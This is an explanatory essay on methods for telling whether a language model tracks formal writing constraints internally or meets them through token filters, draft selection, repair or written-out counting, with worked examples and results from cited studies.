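# How to tell whether a language model tracks a formal constraint internally or meets it by filtering, redrafting or written-out counting

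## What does it mean for a model to keep track of a formal constraint?

A formal constraint is a rule about the form of a text that a program can check, such as a maximum line width, a word count, a rhyme scheme or a ban on one letter. Text from a large language model can meet such a constraint in several ways. The model may keep a running record of the constraint in its internal computation. A separate program may block words that would break the rule. Someone may discard the outputs that break it, or the model may write out a count and read it back. The finished text can be identical in all of these cases.

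Human writing poses the same problem. Around the year 2000, a player known as rs1n published a guide to the video game *Super Metroid*. According to Gruber, who writes the weblog Daring Fireball, the guide has over 17,000 words in lines of 75 characters, and its right-hand margin is straight in a monospaced font (one in which every character is equally wide). Other plain-text authors of the period got that effect with extra spaces and the occasional hyphen, but rs1n used neither. In a note at the end, rs1n wrote "I just chose words carefully" and said that no program had aligned the text.

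Readers have tested this claim about as far as a text allows. In MetaFilter's discussion thread *Super Metroid FAQ/Speed Guide* (2015), one reader searched the roughly 1,700 justified lines for double spaces and found about two inside the lines, which rules out padding. The guide also misspells "missile", but Neatorama's *Game Document is Notable for Something Besides the Game* (2021) points out that the misspelling is the same throughout, so rs1n was not switching spellings to fit the line. Gruber finds the prose stilted and attributes this to words chosen for their length. These observations are decent evidence about the finished text, but they do not show whether the writer anticipated the margin and chose words to reach it, or typed a line, saw that it was two characters too long and retyped it. The only evidence on that point is the author's own account, and "chose words carefully" is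 consistent with both methods.

Researchers can go further with a language model, because they can have it repeat the same writing task with one part of the process removed. To identify the parts that can be removed, we need a rough idea of how a model produces text.

### What a model receives and what it produces

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are often whole words and sometimes parts of words or single characters. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) puts the typical vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, each with its own ID number. The model converts each ID into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of a dozen to more than a hundred layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the layer adds its result to the existing numbers. The numbers the model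 computes for each token at each layer are its activations.

The model uses the activations at the last token to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In Barolo's illustration, after the words "The study found that", the model might give 8% to "participants", 6% to "women" and smaller shares to thousands of others. A sampling procedure then draws one token and adds it to the text, and the model repeats the computation on the longer text. A setting called temperature controls how varied the draws are. Because each draw involves chance, the same prompt can produce a line that meets a length limit on one run and exceeds it on the next. A single success is therefore weak evidence, and the success rate over many runs is more informative.

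Plain sampling means running this loop with no filter, second draft, tools or written reasoning. It is the baseline for everything that follows.

Nothing in the loop supplies the number of characters on the line. The ID for "cat" is an arbitrary integer that does not encode the word's length. Barolo gives this as the reason that language models, until recently, could not reliably count the r's in "strawberry", which they receive as one or a few chunks rather than as letters. Counting tokens is no substitute. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026) found that the number of tokens in a text varies considerably with the kind of text and with the tokenizer, the program that cuts it up, so the common rule of thumb of about four characters per token is unreliable.

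Even so, a model can learn token lengths that it is never given. Some of the evidence comes from an experiment on a different question. *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?* (2026) trained a small network to predict, from a token's embedding alone, whether the token contains a given letter. The experiment had to correct for length, because embeddings carry information about length and a ten-character token is far more likely to contain an "e" than a three-character one. One reason embeddings carry this information is that models learn from how words are used, and usage correlates with length. Short words tend to be frequent function words such as "the", while long words tend to be rarer and carry more content.

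Models seem to find it harder to identify individual letters than lengths. *CharBench* (2025) includes questions that require finding a specific character in a word, and GPT-4o, the best model in that benchmark, did sharply worse as the token containing the character grew longer. GPT-4o is now an old model, so the size of the effect may be different in newer ones. But a limit on line width still requires only the lengths of tokens, while a ban on the letter "e" requires some information about their spelling, so success at one is only weak evidence of success at the other.

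### Where the state of the constraint can sit

Suppose each line can have at most 20 characters, including spaces, and the line so far is "The cat sat on the", which has 18. The obvious continuation, " mat", would add four characters, including the space, and bring the line to 22, which is over the limit. The token " a" would fit, bringing the line to exactly 20, but "the a" is poor English. The model could also write a newline and start the next line with "mat".

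The rule of thumb would fail here. If each of the five words is one token, four characters per token gives 20, a full line, but two places are still free. The process can get this case right other than by luck only if some part of it contains the character count of 18, or something equivalent.

The count may be held in the model's activations. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) calls it the line character count, meaning all characters since the last newline, including those of the current token. A model that tracks the limit internally would add up token lengths as the line grows, compare the total with the limit, and lower the probability of " mat" if it would not fit. To qualify as internal tracking, the count in the activations must affect the next token. If researchers delete the count from the activations (an ablation), the model should still write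 fluent English but break its lines in the wrong places. Gurnee and colleagues found roughly this pattern in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, where deleting the count seriously damaged predictions only when the next token was a newline. Removing anything outside the model, such as a filter, should make no difference if the model tracks the limit internally.

In constrained decoding, the 18 is a variable in an ordinary program. At each step, the program computes how each candidate token would change the line and gives zero probability to those that break the rule, so " mat" cannot come out however high a probability the model assigns it. If the filter is switched off, " mat" should return at the rate set by the model's own probabilities. Ablating the model's internal count while the filter is on should produce no overlong lines, though it might produce lines that end in odd places.

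Selection and repair work on text that already exists. Suppose a line must have exactly 20 characters, including spaces, and the model writes "The cat sat on the mat", which has 22. In selection, a checker rejects drafts until one passes, which is called rejection sampling. In repair, the model revises its own draft, for example to "The cat sat on a mat", which has 20. In both cases, the model didn't need to track the count while writing the first draft, because the measuring came afterwards. First drafts can therefore be used to test for selection or repair. If either is responsible, the first drafts should break the rule much more often than the published lines do.

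A model can also keep the count in the text it generates. If it reasons in writing before it answers (a chain of thought), it may write a running total after each word, such as 3, 7, 11, 14, 18, and use those numbers when it generates later tokens. A user who receives only the final line won't know the count was written. If the model relies on the written count, forbidding it should lower the model's rate of compliance, and falsifying it should mislead the model in a predictable direction. For example, changing the 18 to 12 should make the model treat " mat" as if it fit.

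### Mixed cases

In practice these routes overlap, most clearly when the model writes out a count. To rule out " mat" after writing 18, the model still has to find that numeral, add the length of " mat" and compare the sum with 20, all in its activations. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes written reasoning as external memory and gives an example of how a model reads it. In a task with a loop counter, one attention component looks back at "Step 4" to produce "Step 5". A written count therefore means the model doesn't have to store the total internally, or perhaps do most of the adding, but it still has to make the comparison internally.

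A model that counts in writing may also have a count when it answers directly, but this is an open question in each case. *Counting on Thinking* (2026) uses the term "construction hypothesis" for the view that written thinking forms a count that direct answers lack. The count could also already be there, with writing only making it easier to use. Better performance with written reasoning is compatible with both explanations.

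A count that can be read from a model's activations may also have little or no effect on its answer. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) tested six open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) on a counting task and found a readable count at every depth examined. The researchers then shifted this internal count to see whether the answer would follow. In three models, the answer moved by 0.2 to 0.5 for each item of shift. It would have moved by one if the count fully controlled it, so the count seems to be only a partial influence in these models. In the other three, the answer did not respond to the shift.

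A filter may run at every step without changing the output, because the model would have chosen the newline anyway. Switching the filter off then makes no difference, and the proper conclusion is that it had no effect on this task, even though it was part of the system. But if a model tracks the limit internally and a checker also discards bad drafts, removing either one may do little harm because the other still enforces the limit. An experimenter who removed them one at a time could wrongly conclude that neither matters, because the loss would appear only when both were removed.

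Asking how much each route contributes is therefore more useful than asking which one is the real one. Suppose a model stays within a length limit on 90 lines out of 100 under plain sampling, and on all 100 with a filter. The filter accounts for the last ten lines. The first 90 need another explanation, which might be internal tracking or something simpler, such as a habit of writing short lines.

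### Tracking and planning

A model that tracks a limit represents how close it is to that limit, but it need not have chosen any of the words to come. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) helps distinguish tracking from planning by defining two kinds of planning. Forward planning creates representations at an early position that encode properties of a goal token at a later one, and backward planning uses those representations to generate the tokens in between. The planning is implicit if the representations are in the model's activations and explicit if the model writes them out.

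The cat sentence shows the difference between tracking and planning. A model that only tracks can write "The cat sat on the", detect that two characters are left, and break the line. A model that plans might select "mat" as the last word when it has only written as far as "on", with 14 characters used. Adding " the mat" would take eight more characters and exceed the limit, while " a mat" takes six and fits exactly. The sign of planning would be the choice of "a" over "the", several characters before the line runs out of room. The sentence alone doesn't prove planning, because the self-revising model above also produced "The cat sat on a mat", and a model with no record of the limit would sometimes write it by luck.

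To break lines well, a model needs a guess at the next word as well as the number of characters left on the line. Gurnee and colleagues, who describe these as separate ingredients, give the example of a text wrapped at 50 characters in which the next word is either "tin", which fits, or "aluminum", which does not. They call the guess the "planned next word", but it looks only one word ahead, and the task does not require it to have influenced any earlier words.

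Some constraints require more planning than others. A maximum width requires little, because a model that tracks the count can always end the line early. An exact width, as in rs1n's guide, requires much more, because a writer who only kept count would often reach character 70 with no five-character continuation and have to redraft unless they had looked ahead. Rhyme falls somewhere between. A model could keep track of the required sound, write the line without regard to it and look for a rhyming word at the end, or it could pick the word at the start and build the line towards it. A ban on one letter requires no running total, because whether a new word contains the letter doesn't depend on how many words came before.

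## Could a filter on the next token be doing the work?

Constrained decoding can make any language model obey a formal rule, even a model with no internal record of the rule. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (Reddy, Walker and colleagues, 2026) describes it as widely deployed in commercial interfaces to language models, where it keeps outputs in formats such as JSON that other programs can read. It can also keep lines within a set width, so when every line a model writes fits the limit, a filter is one of the first explanations to rule out.

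### How the filter works

Someone first has to write the rule in a form that a program can follow one character at a time. For a line width, a finite automaton is enough, which is a fixed set of states and a table of moves between them. A limit of 20 characters needs 21 states, numbered 0 to 20 for the number of characters since the last newline. An ordinary character moves the automaton up one state, and a newline moves it back to 0. State 20 has no move for an ordinary character, so only a newline can come next. Programmers usually write the rule as a regular expression, and a library compiles it into the automaton. Here the expression for each line is `[^\n]{0,20}`, which means "between zero and 20 characters that are not newlines". Rules with nesting, such as matching brackets in code, need a parser, which also keeps a list of the brackets still open.

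The program then runs this loop for each token:

1. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, as it would without a filter.
2. The program works out the allowed set A, which contains the tokens after which the text can still end up obeying the rule.
3. It sets the probability of every token outside A to zero (masking).
4. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum so that they add up to one again (renormalisation).
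5. It draws a token from the result, adds it to the text and moves the automaton to its new state.

After "The cat sat on the", the automaton is in state 18. The token " mat" would take it to state 22, which doesn't exist, so " mat" is not in A. The token " a" leads to state 20 and a newline leads to state 0, so both are in A.

Alpay and Senturk (2026), in *Attention Meets Reachability*, formalize this loop and prove that every output that reaches its end marker obeys the rule. An output that hits a token limit first may be incomplete. The proof does not depend on how good the model's probabilities are, so a model with random weights would keep to 20 characters just as strictly, although its lines would be nonsense.

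Some rules are harder to enforce with a filter than others, because the program checks tokens and the rule may concern words. A ban on "e" is easy, since a word contains an "e" only if one of its tokens does. A rule that every word must have more than three letters is harder, because a long word can begin with a short token. In *Most Language Models can be Poets too*, Roush, Basu and colleagues (2023) describe a writing tool they built with 21 filters for properties such as letters, syllables and rhyme, and warn that many of the filters wrongly assume each token is a whole word. Line width is fairly easy to filter, because the program only has to add up characters and handle tokens that contain a newline.

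### How much the filter has to change

Reddy and colleagues use the term feasible mass, written α, for the total probability that the unfiltered model gives to the allowed tokens at one step:

α = Σ p(v), summed over every token v in A

This is the number the program divides by in step 4. If α is 1, the filter changes nothing, and the smaller α is, the more the filter has to change. Reddy and colleagues measure the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to quantify how far one probability distribution is from another. For masking, it equals −ln α, in units called nats.

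Here are two invented models at the same point in the cat sentence, assuming for simplicity that only three tokens are possible:

| Next token | Characters on the line | Model 1 | Model 1, filtered | Model 2 | Model 2, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| newline | 18, then a new line | 0.70 | 0.875 | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| " mat" | 22 (too long) | 0.20 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| " a" | 20 | 0.10 | 0.125 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
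| α | | 0.80 | | 0.10 | |
| −ln α | | 0.22 nats | | 2.30 nats | |

Model 1 behaves roughly as a model that tracks the limit would, while Model 2 behaves as if there were no limit. With the filter on, both always write a line that fits, so compliance under a filter is not evidence for or against tracking.

With the filter off, Model 1 gets past this point without breaking the rule 80% of the time and Model 2 only 10% of the time. These probabilities multiply over a text, so the gap widens quickly. If a ten-line poem had one such choice per line and no other risk, Model 1 would finish it without an overlong line in about 11% of attempts (0.8 to the tenth power), and Model 2 in about one attempt in ten billion. The negative log probabilities of finishing are 2.2 and 23 nats.

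### Why filtered text differs from text the model would have written

Rejection sampling yields the texts the model would have written anyway, minus those that break the rule. Statisticians call this the model's distribution conditioned on the rule. Masking produces a different distribution.

Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) show the difference in *The Parser Already Knows* with a small example adapted from earlier work. A model writes strings of five bits and gives 0 and 1 equal probability at every step, so each of the 32 possible strings has probability 1/32. The rule allows only the 16 strings that start with 1 and the string 00000. These 17 strings were equally likely to begin with, so under true conditioning each should get probability 1/17.

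With the mask applied, both 0 and 1 are allowed at the first step, because each can lead to a valid string, so the program leaves their probabilities at one half each. If the draw is 0, the program then forces four more zeros. The string 00000 therefore comes out half the time instead of one time in 17, and each of the other 16 strings comes out one time in 32. This happens because the mask checks only whether a token can lead to a valid string, not how likely the model is to produce one after that token.

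Reddy and colleagues derived a formula that makes this exact. Under masking, the probability of an allowed text is its original probability divided by the product of the α values at each step. For 00000, α is 1 at the first step and 1/2 at each of the next four, so the product is 1/16 and the probability rises from 1/32 to 1/2. For 10000, every α is 1, so the probability doesn't change. Masking therefore gives the largest boost to texts with steps where the model had put much of its probability on forbidden tokens.

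The same thing can happen with line width. Suppose each line must have exactly 20 characters. After "The cat sat on", the filter allows " the" because some continuation still fills the line exactly. That leaves two characters, and the line may well become "The cat sat on the a". Under true conditioning, " the" would be rare here because it so seldom leads to a sensible 20-character line, and "The cat sat on a mat" would be much more likely.

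### What signs the distortion leaves

*AdapTrack* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a clear example from code completion. A programmer wants the rank of a matrix, and the model's most likely completion, at 57.44%, is `matrix_rank`, a function that the installed version of the software no longer has. The correct replacement, `linalg.matrix_rank`, has a probability of 19.21%, and the unrelated `matrix_power` has 0.20%. A filter on the next token promotes `matrix_power` instead of the replacement. Because other valid functions also start with "matrix", the filter allows that token and only blocks "rank" two tokens later, when the model gives it 99.59%. By then "power" is among the few ways left to finish the name, and the probability of `matrix_power` rises to 57.70%.

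A filter can therefore leave text that reads normally until the rule starts to bind, then continues in a way to which the unfiltered model would have assigned a very low probability. In filtered lines, the signs would be stranded articles and odd short words near the margin. When the rule binds almost everywhere, the damage spreads throughout the text. Roush and colleagues saw heavily filtered models produce gibberish, repetition and even computer code.

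A filter can keep compliance perfect while the quality of the text collapses. In *Gatsby without the 'E'*, Balasubramanian, Gokulakrishnan and colleagues (2025) had several models rewrite *The Great Gatsby* without the letter "e", using a program that banned every token containing it. On the first 200 paragraphs, the complete system produced no words with "e" and scored 0.69 for similarity to the original, where 1 means identical in meaning. Without the extra paraphrasing training the researchers had given the model, it still produced no words with "e", but similarity fell to 0.30 and the share of words missing from standard dictionaries rose from 35% to 63%.

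These signs are useful but not decisive. Gruber also found rs1n's *Super Metroid* guide stilted, apparently because a human had chosen words for their length. Natural-sounding lines don't rule out a filter either, since a filter leaves no sign where α is already close to 1, and newer filters distort less. Özgü and colleagues trained a small add-on that estimates how likely each candidate token is to lead to a valid text, and adjusts the probabilities to match. Averaged over their test grammars, it cut the divergence from the true conditional distribution to roughly a quarter or a fifth of what masking gives, at no more than 1.25 times the running time. The method of Li and colleagues can go back and delete "matrix_" once it turns out to be a dead end.

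Wrong answers are an even weaker sign of a filter, because researchers disagree about whether filters cause them. Reddy and colleagues tested six models on competition mathematics. Asking for JSON in the prompt lowered accuracy by at most 5.2 percentage points, while enforcing it with a mask lowered accuracy by a further 9 to 28 points. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, argue that such losses come from comparing different prompts and output formats, and that a mask matches or improves accuracy when both are held equal. Their proof uses the formula above. No α is larger than 1, so dividing by the α values can never make an allowed answer less likely.

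I think the proof is right, but it holds the model's written reasoning fixed. In Reddy and colleagues' illustrative example, the required format has room only for a final answer, so a mask that applies from the first token also prevents the model from working through the problem in writing. That may explain much of the disagreement.

### How to test for a filter

The most direct control is to run the same weights (the model's learned parameters) with plain sampling, using the same prompt and temperature, and count how many lines meet the constraint.

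Logging α, the total probability the model gives to the allowed tokens at each step, gets more information out of each run. The automaton runs alongside the model to compute α but doesn't change which tokens are drawn. Reddy and colleagues sum ln α along each output to choose the best of several candidates, and the same sum works as a diagnostic.

Early in a line almost any token fits, so α is close to 1 for every model, and averaging over the whole line can hide a large difference between models. If the cat line takes five tokens to reach state 18 and α is 1 for each of them, the average over six steps is 0.97 for Model 1 and 0.85 for Model 2. At the sixth step alone, the values are 0.8 and 0.1. It is also better to log α on text from plain sampling, up to the first violation, than on filtered text. After "The cat sat on the a", the model is continuing a line it would hardly ever have written,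 so its probabilities there are a poor guide to its normal behaviour.

α is also high when a rule is loose. With a limit of 200 characters, nearly any model writing verse would score close to 1. A high α therefore needs to be compared with a baseline, which is the α for the same rule when the prompt doesn't mention it. If Model 1 still gives 0.78 at state 18 without being told about the limit, it was probably going to end the line there anyway, perhaps because short lines are common in verse. If α drops to 0.1, stating the limit is what raised it. A stricter test changes the limit in the prompt from 20 to 30 and keeps measuring α against 20. A model that tracks the limit should now give " mat" a high probability again, so α should fall.

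The rest of the context has to stay the same in these comparisons. Reddy and colleagues deliberately raise α by letting the model write an unconstrained draft and placing it in the context before the filtered answer. A draft or a written count in the prompt could also raise α for line width, and the high α would then be partly due to that text.

### What happens when researchers remove the filter

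Roush and colleagues ran an early version of this comparison. They collected three books written without the letter "e" into a dataset called Lipogram-e, then fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-2-medium, a small model from 2019, on it. Without a filter, the original model broke the rule at a rate of 28.2%. The rate fell to 0.5% after five passes through the data and was still 0.3% after 20, which the researchers considered excessive. With the filter, the rate was zero in every case.

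Roush and colleagues stress that fine-tuned models still break the constraint, but fine-tuning removed about 98% of the violations, so the filter accounts for only the small remainder. That doesn't show that GPT-2 tracked anything as it wrote a line, since a ban on one letter needs no running total. Fine-tuning could have worked simply by making words with "e" unlikely everywhere.

Verse in a fixed metre does need a running total, so it is closer to line width. Jagadeeshan, Bhatia and colleagues (2025), in *Chandomitra*, had models translate English prose into Sanskrit verse in a metre called Anushtubh. A verse has 32 syllables in four quarters of eight, and certain positions in each quarter must be light or heavy. Their filter converts the text so far into a string of light and heavy syllables and checks it against a regular expression and a length limit. They tested NLLB, a translation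 model with 1.3 billion parameters, with and without the filter and with and without fine-tuning on Sanskrit verse. These are the shares of 1,421 test verses that were fully correct in metre:

| | No filter | Filter |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0% | 92.61% |
| Fine-tuning | 1.69% | 99.86% |

The paper's headline figure of 99.86% correct verses comes from the model with both fine-tuning and the filter. Nearly all of that is due to the filter, which alone raised the share of correct verses from zero to 92.61%. Fine-tuning without the filter did teach the model something about length, since the share of verses with exactly 32 syllables rose from 0.92% to 20.76%, but few of those had the right pattern. The paper also compares its 99.86% with 31.24% for GPT-4o, which had no filter. That comparison shows how well the filter works, not that NLLB handles metre better than GPT-4o.

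The quality of the verses fits the distortion described above. Three Sanskrit experts rated 40 verses from the filtered NLLB and 40 from Mistral-Nemo, a fine-tuned model without a filter, for faithfulness to the English on a scale from 1 to 5. The filtered model averaged 2.1 and Mistral-Nemo 3.8, although Mistral-Nemo got the metre fully right in only 52.5% of the full test set.

The same experiments show that a success rate below 100% does not rule out a filter, because real filters can let errors through. The 99.86% applies when the program always takes the most probable allowed token. When it drew tokens at random, at a temperature of 0.7, only 72.56% of verses were correct. This is probably because the published algorithm checks just the 25 most probable tokens and leaves the rest unmasked, so a random draw can pick an unchecked token. In Llama 3.1, an instruction-following model, the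 filter lowered the score of the fine-tuned version from 44.48% to 40.62%. Jagadeeshan and colleagues attribute this partly to the model's tendency to write some English before the verse.

Nguyen and colleagues had models join the last letters of four names, so the answer always has exactly four letters. The models reasoned freely first, and the filter applied only to the final answer. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters scored 53.6% both without a filter and with one that enforced only the JSON format. When the filter also required four letters, the score rose to 71.0%. In one of the paper's examples, a model correctly listed the letters a, a, d and y but then wrote "aaday", which the filter turned into "aady". Anyone who saw only the filtered answer would wrongly conclude that the model had kept the length right by itself.

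### What near misses suggest

An answer one letter too long is wrong, but it is much closer than chance would usually get. Jagadeeshan and colleagues found many similar near misses in verses by GPT-4o, which they ran without a filter and with one example in the prompt. Of these verses, 31.24% were fully correct and another 21.6% had the required 32 syllables but in the wrong pattern. A further 390 verses were one or two syllables off, including 328 with 31 or 33 syllables. Another 19.7%, about 280 verses, missed by more than two syllables, so about half of the verses with the wrong length were off by just one.

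Jagadeeshan and colleagues interpret the cluster as a sign that GPT-4o learned the rule incompletely, rather than as random error. Partial tracking, in which the model keeps a rough count that is often off by one, would produce such a cluster. But there are at least two other explanations. Anushtubh is one of the most common metres in Sanskrit, so GPT-4o could have learned how long such verses usually are and imitated them without counting. It could also have counted correctly but misjudged a single syllable.

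Two further tests would help separate these explanations. Researchers could ask for an unusual length, such as 28 or 36 syllables, and see whether the cluster moves with the request. They could also look at verses whose first half is one syllable too long. A model that tracks the total should tend to shorten the second half to compensate, whereas one that imitates typical half-verses should not.

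Near misses are better evidence about whether a filter was running. A working filter makes a 31-syllable verse impossible, and the fine-tuned NLLB with its filter got the length wrong in only two verses (0.14%). Hundreds of verses with 31 or 33 syllables are therefore strong evidence that no working length filter was running. Having no near misses is weaker evidence that there was a filter, because someone could have thrown them away.

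## Could failed drafts have been discarded or repaired?

Any program that can check the rule can discard failed drafts. It can generate whole outputs until one passes (rejection sampling), or generate a fixed number, n, and show only the one that scores best, such as the line closest to the required width (best-of-n). Both methods work with a commercial model that returns only text, because neither needs access to the model's probabilities. The program can also send a failed draft back to the model for repair.

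### How much selection can add

Let p be the chance that a single draft passes. If the drafts are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one passes is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each draft passes with probability p = 0.3 and n = 8 drafts are sampled independently, the chance that all eight fail is about 6%, so at least one passes 94% of the time. A reported success rate of 94% may therefore come from a model that succeeds 30% of the time and a program that selects a passing draft. Sampling until a draft passes takes only 1/p drafts on average, which is about 3.3 here.

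Gu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Length Controlled Generation for Black-box LLMs*, ran almost this experiment. They asked GPT-4 to summarise news articles in an exact number of words, and 15.7% of its first drafts had the right number. When they let it start afresh up to 15 more times and kept the best draft, 93.8% of the summaries did. The formula gives 93.5% for 16 drafts. GPT-4 is an old model, but the same formula applies to any model.

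The formula assumes that every task is equally hard. Suppose instead that the model succeeds 60% of the time on half the prompts and never on the other half, which averages to 30%. Eight drafts then raise the overall success rate to only about 50%, because extra drafts don't help with the impossible half. *Zero-Shot Strategies for Length-Controllable Summarization* (Retkowski and Waibel, 2025) reports a smaller shortfall for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 summarising video transcripts. With a target of 200 words, 26.8% of first drafts were close enough to count as compliant, and choosing the best of three raised this to 53.1%. The formula predicts 60.8%, so some transcripts must have been harder than others. When p is an average, the formula gives roughly the highest success rate that selection can reach.

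### Whole poems, single lines and single tokens

Small failure rates compound over a long text. If a model gets each line of a sonnet right 90% of the time, all 14 lines are right in 23% of sonnets (0.9 to the fourteenth power). A program that discards whole sonnets needs 4.4 of them on average, or 61 lines, to get one that passes. A program that checks each line and regenerates only the bad ones needs about 16 lines. If the model gets half its lines right, discarding whole sonnets takes 16,384 sonnets on average, while regenerating single lines takes 28 lines.

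*Approximately Aligned Decoding* (Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues, 2024) applies the same reasoning to tokens. If each token has a 5% chance of breaking the rule, only about one in 28,500 texts reaches 200 tokens without an error. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) reports a high failure rate for a strict format. When Llama 3.1 wrote test files for a database program, 2 of 500 drafts followed the required grammar. So discarding whole drafts could plausibly explain a good couplet, but not a long text under a rule that the model often breaks.

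Redrawing line by line takes less computation, but it changes which poems come out. Suppose a program is selecting rhyming couplets and a first line ends in "month". The program keeps the line because it fits the width, although hardly any second line can rhyme with it. A program that checked whole couplets would discard nearly all that began this way. Selection can also happen within a line. The limerick generator in *There Once Was a Really Bad Poet* (2021) stores many partial lines at once, filtering and scoring them as they grow.

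Selection applied to single tokens is equivalent to the filter in the previous section. Drawing tokens until one is allowed gives each allowed token the same probability as masking the disallowed tokens and renormalising. In *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding*, Li, Rahili and Zhao (2025) enforce their rules by redrawing because it is faster when the first token drawn is usually valid.

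Melcer and colleagues treat these methods as one algorithm with different settings for how far to go back after an error. Masking removes only the offending token, an exact method returns to the beginning, and their own method goes back a variable distance, usually a short one. They tested it by asking Mistral 7B for texts without a given vowel, using 25 prompts. Under plain sampling, every text received the lowest mark for following the rule. With variable backtracking, no text contained the forbidden letter, and human raters gave the writing 4.52 out of 5, close to the 4.68 for plain sampling and well above the 3.56 for masking. A fluent text without the letter "e" can therefore come from a model that fails every time under plain sampling.

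### Why the published texts cannot settle the question

Suppose each line must have exactly 20 characters. Model A writes "The cat sat on a mat" 20% of the time and "The dog sat by a log" 10% of the time, and its other lines are all the wrong length. After a program discards the failures, two thirds of the remaining lines are about the cat and one third are about the dog. Model B writes only these two lines, the first two thirds of the time and the second one third of the time. Someone who saw only the published lines couldn't tell which model wrote them, however many lines there were.

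The same is true of rejection sampling in general, because it conditions the model's distribution on the rule without distorting it. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (2025) describes conditioning as the only method that keeps the relative probabilities of all valid texts. Rejection-sampled text therefore has no more of the stranded articles and odd short words that masking can leave near the margin than the model's own successful lines do. Retkowski and Waibel's results fit this, since GPT-4o chose their best-of-three summaries over unselected ones 50.3% of the time, which is about chance.

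More elaborate methods reach the same distribution while rejecting fewer drafts. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that starts by sampling without constraints. As the model writes each draft, the program records every next token that would make the constraint impossible to meet, and subtracts that token's probability from later draws. The paper proves that the accepted texts still follow the conditional distribution exactly. In its software-testing tasks, the program was rejecting 70 to 95% of drafts after 100 samples, whereas a method that recorded only the failed drafts could still be rejecting over 99% after 1,000. Undistorted text therefore doesn't rule out a program that blocks tokens, either.

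Another family of methods, Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), redrafts the same text repeatedly. In the version by Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues, the first text comes from masking. The program cuts it at a random point, has the model rewrite everything after the cut, again with masking, and then decides whether to replace the old text x with the new text y. It does so with probability:

min(1, P(y) q(x|y) / (P(x) q(y|x)))

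P is the probability the unfiltered model gives a text, and q(y|x) is the chance of proposing y when the current text is x. The rule favours texts with high probability under the model and corrects for those the rewriting step proposes too often. A reader sees only the last version. Over many rounds, its distribution approaches the conditional distribution, although Parys and colleagues warn that early samples from such methods can be badly biased.

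Discarded drafts add computation. Melcer and colleagues measured this with a generation ratio, the number of times the model ran divided by the number of tokens in the final text. When the task was to avoid a given vowel, the ratio was 1 for plain sampling and for masking, 4.2 for variable backtracking and 321 for the exact method, which often hit its limit of 2,000 runs after a few words. Someone with a log of model runs can therefore detect discarded drafts, but a ratio of 1 doesn't rule out masking. An outsider can learn less from response times, because a company can generate all its drafts in parallel.

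### When the experimenter does the selecting

A researcher who analyses only successful completions is in effect doing rejection sampling. For example, a model that doesn't track length might write lines of 16 to 25 characters, with each length equally likely. One line in ten would have exactly 20 characters. If the researcher kept only those, every line in the dataset would look as if the model had aimed for 20.

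Some studies of rhyme keep only the couplets that rhymed, which makes sense if the question is what happens inside the model when it succeeds. But such a dataset can't show how often the model succeeds, so the study also needs to report how many couplets it dropped.

Lenient scoring is a less obvious form of selection. *CAPITU* (2026), a benchmark for following instructions in Brazilian Portuguese, gives each response a strict score and a loose score. The strict score uses the response as generated. The loose score also tests versions with the first line, the last line or formatting marks removed, and accepts the response if any version passes. This avoids failing a response just because the model added a heading. But it also gives the model extra chances to meet a formal constraint, so a 15-line poem would pass a loose test for exactly 14 lines.

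Readers can't tell from the finished texts whether failed drafts were discarded or repaired, so the researcher has to control for this in the procedure. The researcher should fix n before seeing any output, report the first draft's score separately and publish every draft, including the failures. Retkowski and Waibel released all of the more than six million summaries they generated, so others can recompute the success rate of the first drafts.

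### Repairing a draft

Repair starts from the failed draft. The model may correct itself in the visible answer or in a chain of thought that the user never sees. Or a program may measure the draft and send the result to the model, which tries again.

The source of the feedback matters a great deal. *A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning* (2025) concludes that repeated correction helps considerably when the feedback comes from a reliable outside source, while a model that corrects itself can amplify its own biases. Gu and colleagues separated the effects of selection and feedback by giving Llama 3.1 the exact-length task in four ways:

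| Procedure | Summaries with exactly the right number of words |
|---|---|
| First draft | 7.7% |
| Best of the first draft and five fresh ones | 38.8% |
| Five rounds of revision, without telling the model the length | 40.2% |
| Five rounds of revision, telling the model how many words to add or delete | 93.3% |

The second figure is almost exactly the 38.2% that the formula predicts for six independent drafts. In the third procedure, the model could see its previous attempt, and the program used a form of MCMC to decide which version to keep. This was hardly better than starting over. The large gain came from telling the model its word count and how far it was from the target. Llama 3.1 could evidently lengthen or shorten a summary by a given number of words, but it lacked a reliable measurement of the summary's length. This is some evidence that the model had no accurate internal word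 count, or at least none that it could use when revising.

Retkowski and Waibel's results for Llama 3 show how much the outcome depends on the starting point. These are the shares of summaries close enough to the target length:

| Target | First draft | Best of 3 | One revision with measured feedback | Revision with several candidates, best kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 words | 79.7% | 98.5% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
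| 100 words | 84.0% | 98.6% | 98.6% | 100.0% |
| 150 words | 55.6% | 83.5% | 92.6% | 99.7% |
| 200 words | 26.8% | 53.1% | 57.0% | 87.8% |
| 150 characters | 7.0% | 17.4% | 18.6% | 46.8% |

The last row is the closest to line width. Retkowski and Waibel found that asking for about 24 words instead of 150 characters raised first-draft compliance from 7.0% to 52.1%. Adding selection and revision raised it to 90.1%. Someone who read only that final figure could not tell that the model managed 7.0% when asked directly.

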